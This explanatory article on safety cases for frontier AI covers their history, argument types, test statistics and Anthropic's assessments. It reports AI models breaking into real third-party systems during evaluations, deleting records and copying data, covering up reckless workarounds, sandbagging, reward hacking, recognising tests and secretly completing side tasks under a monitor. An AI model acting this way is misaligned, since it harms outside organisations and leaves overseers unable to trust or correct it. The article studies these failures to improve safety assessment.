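# Deployment scope in frontier AI safety cases: what must be bounded besides alignment

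## What a safety case is and how its argument is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as starting up a plant, putting an aircraft into service or releasing an AI model. A reviewer looks for flaws in the argument, and a board or a regulator then decides whether to go ahead. Operators of nuclear stations, railways and military aircraft have used safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI developers have been trying to apply the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models available.

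*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes in full a standard definition of a safety case, from the British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. The argument has to make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The case therefore covers only the stated use and conditions, just as a crane certified to lift ten tonnes in still air isn't certified to lift twelve tonnes or to work in a gale. Developers collect a lot of evidence that an AI model is well aligned, meaning that it tends to act as its developers and users intend. This evidence belongs in a safety case, but it doesn't determine what the model may access, how long it may run alone or how many copies may run at once.

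### From reactors to AI models

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and *Regulatory reform*, a short history by the consultancy Risktec, traces the idea to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Licence conditions cited in guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still require the operator of a nuclear site to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to arrange periodic reviews of its cases.

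Other industries followed, mostly after accidents. Risktec cites the chemical plant disasters at Flixborough (1974) and Seveso (1976), and the European law that resulted from them. Until then, assurance in such industries had largely meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that critics came to distrust these rules because they gave a company little reason to think through the safety of its own system as a whole. Safety cases made the company responsible for doing so. The defence, aerospace and rail industries adopted them, as did makers of self-driving cars more recently.

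Safety cases have also failed badly. In September 2006 fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. The military had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the manufacturers. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry into the loss, discusses the failure in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the case, and few of them knew it existed. Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety", as the case left 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, without proper closure or mitigation.

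Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general described old aircraft "as designed" and ignored later ageing and wear, which bears directly on scope. The Nimrod fleet had a history of fuel leaks, and from the late 1990s the RAF flew it much harder, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He found a similar problem on the railways. A witness at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash said that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case suited the circumstances at all.

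He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have them written in-house with help from the people who operate the equipment, and call them "risk cases". He also adopted the view of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that no system is absolutely safe and that systems normally go into service with limitations, so the case should argue that the risks are under control.

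### Objectives, arguments, evidence and scope

Two 2024 papers introduced safety cases for frontier AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) set out the kinds of argument a developer could use to show that a system will not cause a catastrophe. In October, Buhl and colleagues described the parts every case needs and how companies and regulators might use one. Later authors have mostly built on these two papers. Feakins and colleagues, though critical, still treat them as the foundation, and note that researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took their templates directly from Clymer and colleagues' scheme. The closest thing to a public safety case at present is a developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports.

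Buhl and colleagues name four parts of a safety case. The objectives define "safe enough"; in their illustration, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The arguments break the objectives down into smaller claims that together imply them. The evidence is observable facts that support the smaller claims, such as test results, expert judgements or records of use. The scope is the range of conditions under which all of this holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

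Unlike a checklist of steps, a safety case is about an outcome. A developer that has run every recommended test must still explain why passing those tests makes the harm improbable enough. The same goes for a safety framework, the company-wide policy that sets which safeguards a developer will add at which level of capability. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer must show both that it followed its framework and that following it keeps the risk acceptable.

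For the scope, they ask for a detailed description of the system and its intended deployment, a list of the changes the case covers and those that require a new one, and any time limit, assumption or excluded use. Their sketch allows for a year's expected progress in prompting and in scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and memory), with a further margin for additional training. When the system exceeds that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case.

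Defining the scope of a safety case is harder for a frontier model than for a reactor, which does one thing in one place. Developers have so far released frontier models to very large numbers of people for any use those people think of, and nobody can examine all the resulting risks one at a time. Buhl and colleagues think that developers may have to limit their safety cases to particular applications as models become more capable. They add that developers and society both have an interest in widening the scope again wherever assurance allows it.

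The broadest distinction in an AI model's scope is between training, internal deployment and external deployment. During training, the developer is still changing the model, but a model that learns by carrying out tasks with tools is already running commands on real computers. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often before release. Clymer and colleagues give the example of automating machine-learning research. The company knows these few users, but the model may be working close to the company's source code, its computing clusters and the model's own weights, which are the numbers needed to run a copy. In external deployment, customers or the public use the model for far more tasks, and the developer knows much less about each one. AISI ties a safety case to "a particular training or deployment context", so a case for use by customers does not cover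 use by the developer's own staff, or the reverse.

### A small case for a coding agent

Suppose a software company gives its engineers a coding agent, a language model that can read files, write code and run commands by itself. A very short safety case for it might contain the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | In the context below, the agent does not pose an unacceptable risk of serious damage to the company's systems or its customers. |
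| Context | One model version; the company's own engineers; sessions of up to an hour; an isolated machine that holds a copy of the code, with no internet and no passwords for the live systems. |
| Behaviour claim | The agent seldom attempts a harmful action. Evidence: results on simulated coding tasks and three months of records from use. |
| Isolation claim | A harmful action cannot reach anything beyond the isolated machine. Evidence: a security team tried to break out and failed. |
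| Review claim | Engineers catch harmful code before it enters the product. Evidence: a trial in which staff planted faulty changes among the agent's work. |
| Assumption | The work that engineers give the agent resembles the work in the tests. |
| Defeater | The agent can tell a test from real use, and behaves better in the test. |

Engineers often draw such an argument as a tree, in what they call goal structuring notation. (Haddon-Cave has seen trees that were yards long, and warns that there is a false comfort in complexity.)

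A defeater is a reason that, if true, would make a step of the argument fail. If the defeater in the table is true, the test results could all still be correct, but they wouldn't support any conclusion about real use. AISI therefore wants developers to look for reasons against their own case and to hire red teams, people whose job is to attack the safeguards. A failed attack is weak evidence if the attackers were weak, so the isolation claim also needs an argument that the security team had the skill and enough incentive to get out if a way out existed.

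The case depends on all three of its claims, so doubts about them accumulate. Clymer and colleagues give the rule for two claims as P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). A reader who gives each of the three claims a 95 per cent probability, and treats them as independent, can be only about 86 per cent confident (0.95³) that all three are true. The doubts may also have a common cause. If the agent behaves well only under test, it may also write harmful code that looks innocent to a reviewer, in which case the review fails just when the company needs it as a backup.

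Suppose the company then gives the agent a password for the live systems so that it can put finished changes into service itself. The model and its test results are the same, so the behaviour claim is as good as before. The isolation claim, however, becomes false as soon as the password works. The security team's report is still accurate about the machine the team examined, but the isolation claim no longer follows from it because the agent's setting has changed. The top claim depends on isolation, so it fails too, however good the agent's record.

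Or suppose the company leaves the isolation alone and lets the agent work through the night. This time the weak point is the assumption, because the company is using hour-long tests to draw conclusions about sessions of nine or ten hours. Clymer and colleagues call a systematic difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use a distribution shift, and one of their examples is a system that runs for longer than its evaluators ran it. The agent may behave just as well in the ninth hour, but nobody has shown that it does. The engineers also have a night's worth of code to read in the morning, whereas the trial behind the review claim gave them an hour's worth.

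### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

The behaviour claim and the isolation claim are different kinds of argument, and different changes invalidate each one. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds, which they explain by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond.

An inability argument claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A red team lists the ways the system or its users could cause the harm, then designs proxy tasks, which are safe exercises chosen so that a system that fails them could not manage the real thing. The developer tests the model on these tasks, trains it on demonstrations of them to rule out a hidden ability, and tests it again. The result has to hold for the whole deployment window, the period the case covers, during which somebody may invent better scaffolding.

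A safety case can argue that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. This argument is attractive because it hardly depends on the model's permissions, but it weakens as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate it as potentially strong evidence that scales poorly, since a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. In 2024, AISI still thought capability tests were enough to deal with certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Buhl and colleagues, writing in the same year, expected that developers would no longer be able to make this argument if capabilities kept growing.

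In a control argument, the developer assumes that the system and some of its users will follow the most effective strategy for causing harm available to them, and then shows that the restrictions on the system still hold. The argument depends on what the system can do against the restrictions of one particular setting. It also depends on the security of the weights, because a thief could run the model without the restrictions. It is difficult to avoid claims about disposition altogether. If a second model monitors the first, someone has to show that the monitor is reliable, and Clymer and colleagues say that this takes a trustworthiness argument.

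A trustworthiness argument claims that a model won't cause harm even if it could, because it is disposed to behave well. Alignment evidence belongs in this part of the safety case. The developer has to show that the model behaves well wherever people can judge its behaviour reliably, and that it will keep behaving well throughout the deployment window. Good behaviour is easier to show in tests than in deployment, where the model receives many more inputs. Failures too rare to appear in an evaluation may occur in deployment, and conditions there may differ from the evaluation in some way that matters. Clymer and colleagues thought that a cautious argument of this sort for advanced systems would probably require fundamental advances in research.

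The last kind of argument, deference, relies on the word of an AI adviser that judges the system's safety at least as well as the human decision-makers and reports its judgment honestly. Someone must therefore establish the adviser's own capability and disposition. Clymer and colleagues did not consider any AI system in early 2024 credible enough for this role. The adviser would also need to know the deployment setting, because its judgment of a coding agent on an isolated machine would not apply to the same agent with a password.

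The case above combines trustworthiness (the behaviour claim) with control (isolation and review). It has no inability argument, and probably couldn't have one, since an agent that can write useful code can also write harmful code. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four types of argument in order as systems become more powerful. Safety cases would then depend increasingly on the system's setting and disposition, and the setting is the one a company can change in an afternoon.

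### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases, think the AI literature has adopted the term without much of the method. A safety engineer begins by describing the system and its context and identifying hazards, the potential sources of harm. The engineer eliminates hazards where possible, reduces the risk from the others, and records who accepts the residual risk, which is what remains after all the safeguards. The argument grows out of this work, and the people responsible maintain it from the first design until the system goes out of service. The three researchers write that papers on AI safety cases, by contrast, mostly justify a finished model at deployment. They draw a comparison with aviation, where an aeroplane is fit to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test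 flight without a crash is only one part of the argument.

The York researchers imply, though they do not quite say, that AI researchers start from a menu of argument types when they should start from the hazards. Their own example starts from hazards, as safety engineers do. It places two hazardous events under the top claim: deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They also criticise details, such as a published template that attaches evidence directly to a claim about cyberattacks with no argument in between. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read an independent "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case, but the York researchers object that the British defence ministry, among others,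 had examined risk cases and rejected them.

The two 2024 papers can be fairly defended against part of this criticism. Clymer and colleagues propose a six-step procedure modelled on failure modes and effects analysis, an established engineering method. The developer describes the whole system and the proposed deployment, specifies the unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and divides the system into smaller groups of models, people and software. It then uses the four kinds of argument to assess the risk from each group alone and from all of them together, so the outcomes are specified before the arguments are made. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking a case after approval and to revoke it if new evidence undermines it. Buhl and colleagues call for a document that the developer begins during design and keeps updating after release, as the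 York authors acknowledge.

Another possible reply is that the comparison with aviation has limits. An engineer can point to the decision that made a wing strong enough, but a developer can seldom do the same for a model's honesty, because it comes out of a training process that nobody yet understands well. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished product than one for an aeroplane does. This explains the emphasis on late evidence, but it hardly justifies cursory work on hazards. A thorough list of what the model could damage becomes more useful if nobody can vouch for its internal workings.

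The criticism about hazards seems largely right. Clymer and colleagues do say that they concentrate on deployment decisions, and they define a catastrophe as something like billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. An agent that deletes one customer's database falls far below that. The York researchers ask when a known fault would start to count as a hazardous event, and who decides, and the AI literature has no settled answer. The order of work matters for alignment evidence too. A developer with an excellent record in behavioural tests will be inclined to write a trustworthiness argument because it has the evidence for one. If it starts from the hazards of the coding agent, it has to ask what the password gives access to before it asks about the agent's character.

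### Putting the factors into one formula

Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is; Feakins and colleagues take this definition from an international standard. For a system that carries out many tasks under some supervision it helps to divide the quantity further:

expected loss = N × p × (1 − m) × s

N is the number of tasks over some period, and p is the average chance of a harmful failure per task. m is the share of failures that a person or a safeguard stops in time, and s is the average loss from a failure that nothing stops. N × p is the expected number of harmful failures. Multiplying by (1 − m) gives the expected number that nothing stops, and multiplying by s gives the expected loss in money, lives or whatever unit the case uses. The formula is specific to this reference and is not a standard in the field. It is true almost by definition,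 so its usefulness depends on how well a developer can estimate the four factors.

Expected loss can also be the same for a thousand small losses spread over a year, a thousand that all happen on the same afternoon, or one enormous loss. Clymer and colleagues instead consider the probability that at least one of n subsystems causes a catastrophe. If each had an independent probability p of doing so over the deployment window, this would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. They reject this model as naive, partly because a company that catches one serious attempt may withdraw the system, preventing later attempts. Failures that happen all at once leave developers no time to react. A safety case that concerns catastrophes therefore needs a ceiling on their probability, like the one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues use for illustration, in addition to any figure for expected loss.

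Every factor depends on the scope. N grows with the number of users, copies and hours. A value of p applies only to one model version, one range of tasks and sessions of a certain length. The value of m depends largely on whether anybody looks at an action before it takes effect, and s depends on what the system can reach. When the company in the example handed over the password, it raised s and probably also lowered m, since changes could now go live before an engineer had read them. When it let the agent run overnight, it raised N, made m harder to keep high and left p unknown for the later hours.

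Alignment evidence bears mainly on p. It has some bearing on the other factors, since a model that conceals its failures lowers m, and one that aims at damage will tend to choose failures with a high s. But behavioural tests don't measure how many copies a company will run next month or identify which systems a password opens. If a developer halves p through better training and then triples N, with m and s unchanged, the expected loss rises by 50% even though the model is better aligned.

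## What alignment evidence can and cannot establish

Nobody can directly observe p, the chance of a harmful failure per task. Developers have to infer how a model will behave for other people on other work from how it behaved in certain tests, what was found in its training records, or what staff noticed during a few weeks of use. Each kind of evidence requires a different inference, which can go wrong in different ways.

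Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) draws on all the main kinds of evidence. The April report covers the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily but only a small set of customers could try. Anthropic itself lists most of the weaknesses described below.

### Five kinds of evidence and what each assumes

In a behavioural test, evaluators put the model in an invented situation and record what it does. Much of this work is now automated, with one model inventing the scenario and playing the users and tools, and another grading the result. Evaluators then infer that the model will behave the same way in real use. This inference holds only if the scenario resembles real use in the respects that affect the model's behaviour, and if the grader recognises failures.

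An audit is a wider search for bad tendencies, using any method available. If competent auditors look hard and find nothing serious, developers infer that there is nothing serious to find. They can check how far to trust this inference by training a model to misbehave and giving it to the auditors. Anthropic had run four such exercises by April 2026 and counts the earlier ones as successes, although in some of that work an automated auditor working alone found the planted behaviour only seven times out of ten. In the latest exercise, the model put bugs into code only after several sessions that shared the same memory file, and the audit missed this. Anthropic says that its monitoring does catch this behaviour and that nothing in its current internal use would trigger it. However, a new tool that shared memory between sessions could trigger it.

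Some researchers study the patterns of activity inside the model. In one technique, realism steering, they suppress the patterns associated with recognising a test and see whether the model then behaves worse. With Mythos Preview, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly compliance with harmful instructions, and changed deception and power-seeking little. These results are reassuring only if the researchers found the right patterns and a model with those patterns suppressed acts as it would in real use. Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that behaved well only during tests.

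Training records support a different inference, that a bad tendency would leave traces in the data that produced it. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Anthropic's monitors check this training for reward hacking, in which the model collects the reward without properly doing the task. In a trial, the monitors caught about 90 per cent of realistic hacks. But Anthropic names kinds of misalignment that this monitoring would not show: habits left over from earlier training on text, harmful lessons drawn from individually harmless examples, and deliberate concealment.

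People may also see a sign of misbehavior and not know what it means. Monitors caught some cheating while Mythos Preview was in training, but Anthropic could not tell how it would carry over to real work. When staff began using early versions, the model sometimes took reckless steps to get around an obstacle and, in rare cases, seemed to cover them up.

The last kind of evidence is experience with earlier models and with early use of the new one. Earlier models showed no sign of consistent hidden aims, and a similar training process should produce a similar model. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger advance over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, than any earlier model had been over its own. Early use by staff is real use, so nobody has to ask whether the model thought it was being tested. This use, rather than the test suite, revealed the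 most worrying behaviour of early Mythos Preview. But one company's staff encounter a limited range of situations in their normal work, and they discover failures only when those failures affect them.

All five kinds of evidence are better at revealing a fault than at ruling one out. One clear case of a model hiding its actions shows that this can happen. Using a clean record to rule it out requires a further argument, partly arithmetical, about how much the record covers.

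### How many clean tests it takes

If a developer runs n independent tests, each with probability p of failure, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This drops below 5 per cent once np passes 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So if the failure rate were higher than 3/n, at least 95 per cent of such test series would include a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three and, when no failures are seen, treat 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

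With 3,000 clean tests, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. A model that carries out 10 million tasks a day could fail up to 10,000 times a day and still be within that bound.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the true rate, not an estimate of it. That rate may be far lower, or zero, and the developer may have good grounds for thinking so, such as the record of earlier models. But then the claim rests on those grounds, and the 3,000 tests add little support.

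Real test suites also contain fewer independent tests than they appear to. To measure one fault in its models' reasoning, Anthropic used twelve scenarios, each run five times. Sixty runs without a failure would put an upper bound of 5 per cent on the failure rate. But if a model does much the same thing every time it meets a given scenario, there are only twelve independent tests, and the bound rises to about 22 per cent. Graders also make errors, and one that notices only half of all failures doubles the bound.

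The main attraction of evidence from use is its volume. At 10 million tasks a day, ordinary use would supply 30 million in three days, which is more than anyone will write as careful tests. This makes it possible to measure rates too low for a test suite of normal size to detect. Anthropic, for example, reported that Mythos Preview was dishonest about its reckless actions, or made them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002 per cent of its responses (two in a million). However, this figure includes only the cases that the monitoring noticed, and each of them had already happened in somebody's real work.

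### Why tests are a poor sample of use

The rule of three also requires the tests to be a representative sample of the tasks the model will later do. For frontier models, this is the assumption most likely to be false, and running more tests of the same kind does not make the sample more representative.

Alignment evidence is limited partly because nobody can sample uses that don't exist yet, and people keep connecting models to new software and giving them new work. Anthropic attributes much of the remaining risk of undetected tendencies to such new uses. In its example, its own staff might adopt a new scaffold that brings out behaviour nobody has seen.

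Rare triggers are a separate difficulty. Anthropic contrasts coherent misalignment, where a model pursues much the same bad aim in most situations, with context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under particular conditions. Audits are better at finding the coherent sort, simply because there are more places to run into it. Suppose instead that some situation comes up once in a million tasks, and that the model fails in four out of five such cases. A fair sample of 3,000 tasks has about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing the situation at all, so the developer will almost certainly report a clean result. At 10 million tasks a day the situation comes up ten times a day, and the people it happens to face a failure rate of 80 per cent. The average failure rate, 0.8 in a million, is correct and tells them nothing useful. (If whatever triggers the failure reaches many copies of the model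 at once, the failures will also arrive together, which is a matter for the section on wide deployment.)

The model may also recognise the test. UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted it unprompted. AISI called this its most encouraging finding, but it also found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real deployment data when asked to. This does not show that the models notice the difference without being asked, or that they would act on it if they did. But evaluators can no longer argue that the models had no way of telling tests from deployment. If a model behaves differently under test, even 30 million tests without a failure bound only its failure rate in tests.

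People usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, but it can also behave worse because it believes nothing in the test is real. This becomes dangerous when the model mistakes a real system for a simulated one, as Anthropic's models did in 2026.

### Four break-ins during evaluations

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real systems belonging to other organisations. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and find hidden information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but the outside partner that built the exercises had misconfigured them, and the models could reach the open internet. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests. The runs lasted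 between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one because it left out a set of transcripts. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought a model could have had internet access, and the company disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, it came across the omitted transcripts and found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

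Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Fifteen outside systems, all probably run by security companies that examine new software, installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into that company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name, copied its users' data and deleted records. An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down on schedule, and broke into neighbouring systems that it took to be part of the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, tried to abandon the task but couldn't because of a fault in the test software, and ended up inside a third party's machine.

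In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and it found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

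The main evidence for this came from Mythos 5. Researchers took the outputs the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies classified 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1 per cent of its actions during the incident. The researchers also replayed parts of the transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to write that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

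Reminders about which systems were in scope quickly lost their effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next step, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words also picked up an indication that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning called it simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can produce false descriptions.

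Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real and assumed that it had permission. In replays it took some action against the company about 69 per cent of the time. Evidence that the company was long established made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. So two models did comparable damage for different reasons, and what would have stopped one would not reliably have stopped the other. A test score that records only whether the model attacked would not show this difference.

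The internal research model looks better in the original transcript because it recognised a real company's name and stopped by itself, but stopping was probably luck. When researchers replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of runs. Anyone who read only the original transcript would have attributed the stop to good character.

Anthropic admits that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its earlier publications had described milder forms of both faults, but it did not know how far they could go. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise with conflicting signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. These rates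 should be interpreted cautiously, because the automated auditor was pushing the models towards bad behaviour and a model that concluded it was in a simulation was right. Nobody knows how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

Even so, the exercise explains how the audit could miss something so large. The four incidents involved seven runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 70 million. Treating that as the failure rate would greatly overstate the models' safety, because in most of those transcripts the model had neither an impossible task nor an open connection. In simulations with both, Mythos 5 failed most of the time. The auditors had overlooked this kind of situation, and no number of extra tests in other situations would have made up for it.

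The assessment is also Anthropic's own. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

### The dispute over unknown propensities

Five months before that assessment, Anthropic concluded "with moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk. The audit and early use had shown only one worrying pattern, the reckless workarounds. Either the model had no other dangerous tendency, or it had one and hid it, or it had one that Anthropic's assessment never brought out. Anthropic reached its conclusion by arguing against the last two possibilities.

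To rule out hiding, Anthropic relied on tests of whether the model could keep a secret. Mythos Preview, like other recent models, could not reliably protect a password through a long conversation with an investigator. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to carry out a secret side task while a monitor watches. Mythos Preview succeeded undetected 3.8 per cent of the time when it used long written reasoning, which is still low but up from roughly zero in earlier models. To rule out a tendency that nobody had triggered, Anthropic relied on early use by its staff, which probably gave the model chances to do most of the harmful things Anthropic was concerned about.

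The argument about hiding is partly circular, because a model that wanted to seem safe could fail the secrecy tests on purpose (sandbagging). Anthropic says it cannot rule this out. In one transcript from another test, Mythos Preview chose a worse answer over a better one to look less suspicious. Anthropic thinks sandbagging on the secrecy tests is unlikely, partly because scores on the side tasks follow a plausible trend from model to model, and a model would find it hard to fake a score that fit the trend.

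Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrusted models under control, considers assessments of this sort weak evidence. That is right if the auditors would miss most dangerous models. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden dangerous tendency, and that a safe model always passes the audit. If the auditors would catch nine dangerous models out of ten, a pass lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If they would catch half, it falls to about 5 per cent. If they would catch only one in ten, because the model recognises the audit or because its trigger never comes up, it falls only to about 9 per cent. The only direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant faults and see whether auditors find them, and Anthropic's most recent planted fault went undetected.

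Other critics object to Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released on nearly every dimension it could measure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* includes the objection that the company could at most claim "new high scores on our alignment benchmarks", because working out what an examiner wants is a matter of ability. This is unfair to Anthropic's report, which relies on real use as well as benchmarks. But when scores improve along with capability, we cannot tell from the scores alone whether a model has a better character or is better at guessing what the examiner wants.

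The errors can occur even if the model under test is not deceptive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI agents took over alignment research, even honest agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments. Much of the work has no clear standard of success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed, so errors go unnoticed. Combining sound results wrongly can also lead to overconfidence. Similar problems could already affect assessments that use models as graders. Anthropic's researchers read samples of the grading, but they write that they could not check all of it by hand for the September assessment.

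The incidents count against the method, since Anthropic's auditing later gave no warning about Mythos 5, but they do not refute the April claim, which was about a different model and a particular list of dangers, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. They also suggest that the method is stronger on whether models have a consistent hidden agenda. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, no coordination between models and no attempt to escape oversight. That fits the view that its current models have no such agenda, which is what the April argument was mainly meant to show. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that a model has no dangerous tendency that would appear in an unfamiliar setting.

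### Harms that need no misalignment

A well-aligned model can still contribute to some harms, so even a perfect measurement of alignment would not cover them. Anthropic's April assessment excludes by definition both honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. That is reasonable in a report on alignment, but a safety case that adopted the report's conclusion without stating the exclusion would claim too much.

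The most ordinary failures are honest mistakes. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster. Monitoring flagged both exchanges, but staff did not learn of either one that way, probably because a later filter focuses on more serious threats. The people whose jobs were deleted lost the same work they would have lost to sabotage.

In misuse, the bad intention is the user's. A well-aligned model will refuse an openly criminal request, but many requests are harmless when most people make them, and a model usually cannot check who is asking. A thief and a security engineer may both want to know which of a company's servers lack the latest update. A user can also split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent.

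Manipulated inputs can make a helpful model harm the person it works for. The coding agent from the previous section may read a file in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and carry them out, mistaking them for the engineer's. The engineer and the agent both have good intentions, but a third party who never had access to the agent causes the harm.

False information about its surroundings can mislead a model in the same way, with no attacker involved. In the four break-ins, every model's instructions said it had no internet access. Anthropic still judged the models at fault because they had plenty of evidence that they did have access and explained it away. Some were less at fault than others. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. When researchers replayed the internal research model's run with a clear option to end the task, the model took it every time, soon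 after losing its target. A more careful model would have done less damage, but any agent, human or artificial, can make some mistakes about which systems belong to an exercise if its instructions are wrong. Whether a mistake was honest or careless is a matter of judgement, and a developer who judges generously will report fewer alignment failures without having prevented any harm.

In a company post of 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued that even a perfectly aligned future system could slip out of human control if it went far enough beyond human understanding. NDTV Profit covered the post in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman and Brockman therefore want limits on how much more intelligent than people a system may become. Developers could raise these limits as safeguards and human abilities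 improve. According to Anews, the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Infocom notes that the post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

Keeping a system under control requires people who know when to step in. This is a reply to the objection that Altman and Brockman's claim contradicts itself because a perfectly aligned system would want to stay under control and would help people keep it there. If people cannot follow what a system is doing, they have to rely on its own account of its plans and of whether its intentions are still good, and their approval becomes a formality. A smaller version of this problem exists today, when an engineer approves more code than anyone could read. Altman and Brockman offer an argument, not evidence, and no existing system could test it. The argument is still useful for a safety case because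 it distinguishes showing that a system wants what people want from showing that people can still correct it.

### When outside limits loosen

A safety case still needs alignment evidence, and there is a serious argument that this evidence has to make up a growing share of the case. People give capable models more access because the access makes them useful, and each new permission removes an external barrier to bad actions. The Mythos Preview system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, describes a natural incentive to oversee more capable models less closely. Once a model can act on live systems and nobody checks each step, little would stop it from acting on a bad inclination.

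Anthropic's April assessment had already moved some way in this direction. Mythos Preview had the opportunity to attempt most of the harmful actions under review, so Anthropic could not rule out any of them by citing limited permissions alone. One risk was that the model would poison its successors' training data. Anthropic rated the model's likely lack of any inclination to do so as a moderate protection and every other protection as weak. The argument about that risk therefore relied more on alignment evidence than on anything else.

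Training can also improve behaviour by a useful amount. When Anthropic gave its models simulated tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of an isolated environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Fewer attempts leave monitors with less to catch. Anthropic accepts that the four break-ins would not have happened on properly isolated machines, but insists that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". Isolation failed in exercises that Anthropic believed were closed, and only the model's disposition and the remaining safeguards could then have limited the damage.

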